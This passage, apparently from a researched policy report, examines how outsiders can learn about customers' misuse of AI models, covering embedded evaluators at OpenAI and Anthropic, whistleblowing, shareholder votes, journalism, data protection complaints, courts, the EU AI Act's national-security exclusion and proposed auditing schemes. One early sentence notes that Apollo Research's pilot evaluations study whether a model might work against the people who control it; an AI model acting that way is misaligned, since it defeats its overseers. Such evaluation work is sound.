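- OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete report.
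- Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

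#### Whether the remit reaches customers

OpenAI's first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", according to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). All four topics in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concern whether a model might work against the people who control it. An evaluator studying that question has no reason to check whether, for example, a ministry uses the model to sort phone calls.

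METR's staff at Anthropic could come across customers' uses more easily, for example while examining how the company investigates misuse. But customer data is one of the categories that Anthropic can redact. METR also can't see more than Anthropic does, and Anthropic sees no prompts on classified networks. Anthropic hopes to narrow the gap between what evaluators know and what it knows, but the gap that matters for end use is between what Anthropic knows and what its customers know.

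METR has also studied customers' conversations through the research version of Clio, but Anthropic ran the data collection itself and left out business and API customers.

A modest change could let embedded assessors test whether Anthropic acts when it suspects customers of misuse. They could take 100 cases in which the company suspected a breach of its usage policy, check what its staff did about each, and publish the totals without naming any customer.

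Critics doubt that METR is independent enough for such work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Anthropic published its terms a month later, and METR's freedom to criticise redactions answers part of the complaint. The objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority still stands. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot end its examiners' access by ending a contract.

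Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has a different conflict of interest. It helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it knows more than most evaluators about how customers use models, but some of those customers may also be its clients. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the work.

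### Employees who report misuse

An engineer who helps a customer set up a service can learn its purpose long before an auditor reviews it. Microsoft now lets staff report concerns about the use of its technology through "Trusted Technology Review", a section of its internal portal. Staff can report anonymously, a dedicated team follows up, and company policy forbids retaliation.

Anonymous reporting offers little protection if only five engineers know about a project. Staff may judge the risk of reporting by what happens to colleagues who object openly. Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 after protests on its premises over its Israeli contracts, citing breaches of company policy. Reports made through the portal go to people at the same company, so it can't help much if senior managers already know about the misuse and want to keep the customer.

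A US statute protects some employees who go further. It forbids defence contractors to punish staff for telling an inspector general, a member of Congress or certain other recipients about certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law connected with a military contract. The statute does not cover reports to newspapers, and it might not cover reports of a use that breaks an AI company's policy but no law.

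California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. These are risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of particular kinds. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The law would therefore do little to protect an employee who reported mass surveillance. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive fits surveillance better because it covers breaches of data protection law, but it leaves national rules on classified information in place.

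Those rules severely limit employees with security clearances. The American engineer in the earlier example, who notices that analysts are sorting Americans' messages, can take classified evidence to an authorised inspector general or, through set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress. If she types the same facts into her employer's portal, she may commit a crime. An Israeli employee with an Israeli clearance can't lawfully give Israeli secrets to American inspectors. He would have to complain to the Israeli authorities, but in a case like Unit 8200's, the Israeli state is also the customer.

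A provider could at least let employees with security clearances recommend, without giving reasons, that it reconsider a project. The recommendation would contain no secret details, though the customer might still object that it reveals too much.

### Shareholder votes

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, usually asking the board for a report. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if a majority votes in favor. Investors also know little more than the public does about how customers use a company's technology.

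On 1 July 2025, 59 Microsoft shareholders asked the company to report on how well its human rights due diligence detects customers' misuse of its AI and cloud services. The investor briefing values their shares at more than $80 million, or about 0.002% of the company. It links the Israeli case to others, including Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company that opened Azure accounts through a self-service portal. The proposal did not win a majority at the annual meeting that December. A 2024 proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and other countries with human rights concerns had received a third of the vote.

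Outside shareholders have less influence over Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so no proposal passes if both oppose it. When a proposal gets 20% of all votes, it can mean that about 40% of the votes not held by the founders were in favour. Amazon has no such shares, but its investors have repeatedly voted down proposals for reports on how it vets customers of its surveillance and cloud products.

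A shareholder proposal can produce information even if it fails. Microsoft commissioned the Foley Hoag assessment in response to a shareholder resolution, and critics later used the assessment's recommendation about military customers to identify a specific omission. Votes are a poor measure of harm, however, because many investors judge a proposal mainly by its effect on the share price. The briefing argues largely in terms of lost revenue, lawsuits and reputation.

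### Journalists and freedom-of-information suits

Journalists can ask the people who run a secret system what it does, which is much harder for a provider bound by confidentiality. They depend on sources who risk prison, so they hear about some abuses and miss others. Governments can also stop them from publishing. In Israel, for example, a military censor can cut reports on security matters. Journalists cannot close a customer's account, but their reporting can make it much harder for a provider to claim it did not know how its technology was being used.

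Freedom-of-information laws give outsiders a right to government records. In the United States, anyone can request a federal agency's contract with an AI company, but the agency may withhold classified information and trade secrets. The Intercept had to sue for the Pentagon's AI contracts, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It published them 14 months after the companies signed, and said it was still waiting for documents on other companies' classified deployments.

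A contract shows what the parties promised but not what the military did afterwards. The American law also does not cover companies' own files or foreign governments, and Israel's equivalent excludes the country's intelligence services.

EFF and five other organisations asked the companies directly. Microsoft agreed to respond to their letter. Google had not given a substantive answer to an earlier letter, and Amazon had not acknowledged it.

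### Data protection complaints in Ireland and the Netherlands

A European data protection authority can see content that a provider has promised not to open. Under the GDPR, it can demand access to personal data and to the premises where a company processes it. It can also ban the processing and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches.

These powers can protect Palestinians even though they live outside the EU, because the GDPR applies to personal data processed by a company's European establishment, regardless of whose data it is. According to guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a processor in Europe must follow the GDPR's rules for processors even if its customer is a foreign body that the GDPR doesn't cover. So an authority could investigate Microsoft without having any power over the Israeli army.

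A processor must tell its customer if it believes an instruction breaks data protection law, but a company that never looks at the data may never form that belief. The authority would probably have more success asking about transfers, security and what Microsoft's engineers knew.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained in Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters and the national authority usually leads on cross-border cases. By then Unit 8200 had reportedly moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. An Irish investigator could study logs, bills and emails but might not find the recordings themselves. The Dutch complaint of December 2026 concerns parts of Al Munasseq, the app through which Palestinians request permits. If the app's data are still on Dutch servers, investigators could examine them, and an order could have a practical effect while people still depend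 on the app.

### Legislatures, inspectors general and courts

Public bodies have stronger legal powers than investors or journalists, though these vary. The UK House of Commons business committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 about the redactions in METR's report. A week later White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted version, calling the material "highly commercially sensitive". White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. Commons committees can formally demand papers, but in practice they can rarely force a foreign company to comply. A request for customers' prompts would meet even more resistance, since the customers would object too.

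The US Congress can learn more about secret uses. Its intelligence committees receive classified briefings, can question officials in private and can cut off a programme's funding. They still depend heavily on what agencies tell them, and a member who learns of an abuse usually can't describe it to voters.

Inspectors general investigate from inside government departments. The Pentagon's inspector general could compare the military's records of prompts with the contract terms, which no AI company can do. But the secretary of defense can halt some of the office's inquiries into intelligence or operational plans on national-security grounds, and must then explain why to Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

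A few courts review secret programmes. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually hears only the government's side, but it can refuse to approve surveillance. In 2011 it found that one National Security Agency programme was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year, and the agency had to change it. The judge learned of the problem from the government, which had earlier given the court a misleading description. The court does not approve the AI tools that analysts later use on the results of surveillance.

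Lawsuits in ordinary courts can reveal relevant facts even when the dispute is about something else. Anthropic sued to overturn its blacklisting, and the case produced sworn evidence that the company sees little of how the military uses its technology. If a suit were about the military use itself, the government could invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and a judge might have to dismiss the case.

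### The national-security exclusion in the EU's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, which limits the Act as a basis for supervising risky uses. The exclusion applies to private companies as well as public bodies. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments did not want a common market regulator supervising their armies and intelligence services.

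The exclusion depends on the purpose, so the same software can fall on either side of it:

| Invented case | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A firm builds a targeting system and sells it only to an army | No |
| The army lends the system to police for an ordinary criminal investigation | Yes, for that use |
| A company sells a translation assistant to hospitals and to an intelligence service | Yes for the product, but not for the service's national-security use |

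An AI company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU still has its ordinary duties under the AI Act, such as documenting the model, even if an intelligence service uses it. But the Act gives no regulator a right to ask what the service does with the model.

Defenders of the AI Act's exclusion argue that officials who check chatbots and hiring software are not equipped to judge military operations, and that other laws still bind soldiers and spies. That is a good reason to give the task to a different body, but the Act does not create one. The exclusion also creates an incentive to define national security broadly. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied to a state's demands on telecom companies even when the state cited national security. The AI Act leaves less room for such a ruling because it excludes activities based on their purpose, regardless of who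 carries them out.

### Proposals to close the gap

#### A cleared auditor who reports only breaches

A contract could name an independent auditor who has a security clearance and is acceptable to both sides. The auditor would examine records on the closed network and tell the company only whether it had found a breach, found none, or been refused access. The company would learn nothing about operations but could decline to supply the next model. The auditor could start with the risk scores that Claude Gov already gives prompts, which Anthropic cannot see.

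Suppose a ministry sends a model a million requests a year and 1,000 of them break the contract. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one violation. An auditor who spends five minutes on each request would need 250 hours to check the sample. If only 10 requests break the contract, the same sample has a 3% chance of including one, and the auditor would need to read about 260,000 requests to raise that chance to 95%. Random sampling can therefore expose a routine practice, but an auditor will usually miss a single operation unless the risk scores flag it.

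The main weakness is that the customer controls clearances. A state can pick a friendly auditor, withdraw a difficult one's clearance, or leave a sensitive programme off the list of systems to inspect. The "access refused" answer helps only when the auditor knows the programme exists.

#### Certification by the customer

Governments that export weapons often require the buyer to certify who will use them and to promise not to pass them on. A provider could likewise require a named official to certify each year that the customer has kept to the permitted uses. The official would have a reason to ask subordinates how the technology was being used before signing, and an employee who knew the certificate was false would have something specific to report.

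A customer who intends misuse will sign the certificate anyway, and a state is hard to sue. Worse, the certificate could protect the provider more than the public, because a provider accused of ignoring misuse could produce the customer's signed denial. A provider should therefore not be able to rely on a certificate once a credible warning contradicts it.

#### A shared register of barred customers

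When one provider closes an account for serious misuse, the customer can open another elsewhere. A register shared among providers would warn the next one. Development banks have a similar system, under which a company that one bank bars for fraud can lose access to contracts financed by the others.

A mistaken entry in the register could shut an innocent customer out of the whole market, and competitors who agree not to serve someone may break competition law. The register would need evidence, a right of appeal and an expiry date, and probably a public body to run it. Even then, it would work better against resellers and fraudsters than against states. Amazon, for example, could learn why Microsoft had disabled Unit 8200's services without a register.

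#### Review before signature

Microsoft is strengthening its reviews of national-security contracts before it signs them. At that stage, a provider can still refuse the contract, leave out the most dangerous products, or insist on a right to suspend service. It doesn't need to see customer content to do any of this, or the customer's permission to refuse.

The people who review a deal before it is signed know the least about later uses, and their employer has the most revenue at stake. Google got advice on human rights before it signed the Nimbus contract, but still accepted terms that left it little control over how its technology would be used. A review is more likely to matter if someone outside the sales department can block the deal.

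### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | What can they see? | Who can block them? | What can they stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm chosen by the provider | Internal records and staff, but customer content only if the provider allows it | The provider, through the scope and publication | Nothing directly |
| Embedded assessors | Models and internal practices; customers' uses only incidentally | The AI company, through access and redactions | Nothing directly |
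| Employees | Whatever their work reveals, sometimes the end use itself | Managers, and secrecy law if they hold clearances | Their own work; otherwise they can only warn |
| Shareholders | Public information | The board, or founders with a majority of votes | Usually nothing, since most votes are advisory |
| Journalists | What sources and leaked documents reveal | Censors, prosecutors and silent sources | Nothing directly, but they can prompt others to act |
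| Freedom-of-information requesters | Government contracts and correspondence | The agency, through delay and redaction | Nothing directly |
| Data protection authorities | Personal data and company records within their jurisdiction | A customer that moves the data away; limits of jurisdiction | Unlawful processing |
| Legislatures | Testimony, and classified briefings for some members | Agencies and companies that withhold information | Funding, and future uses through new laws |
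| Inspectors general | Government records, including many secret ones | Department heads in some cases; a president who dismisses them | Little directly; they recommend and refer cases |
| Courts with access to secrets | What the government discloses to them | The government, by incomplete disclosure | Surveillance that needs their approval |
| Cleared auditor (proposed) | Records on the closed network | The customer, through clearances and access | Nothing directly, but the company can refuse further supply |
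| Customer certification (proposed) | Only the customer's own statement | The customer, by signing falsely | Service, if the contract allows suspension for a false certificate |
| Shared register (proposed) | Other providers' decisions to bar a customer | Providers that do not report; competition law | New accounts at participating providers |
| Review before signature (proposed) | The customer's plans and record, but not later uses | Managers who want the sale | The contract itself |
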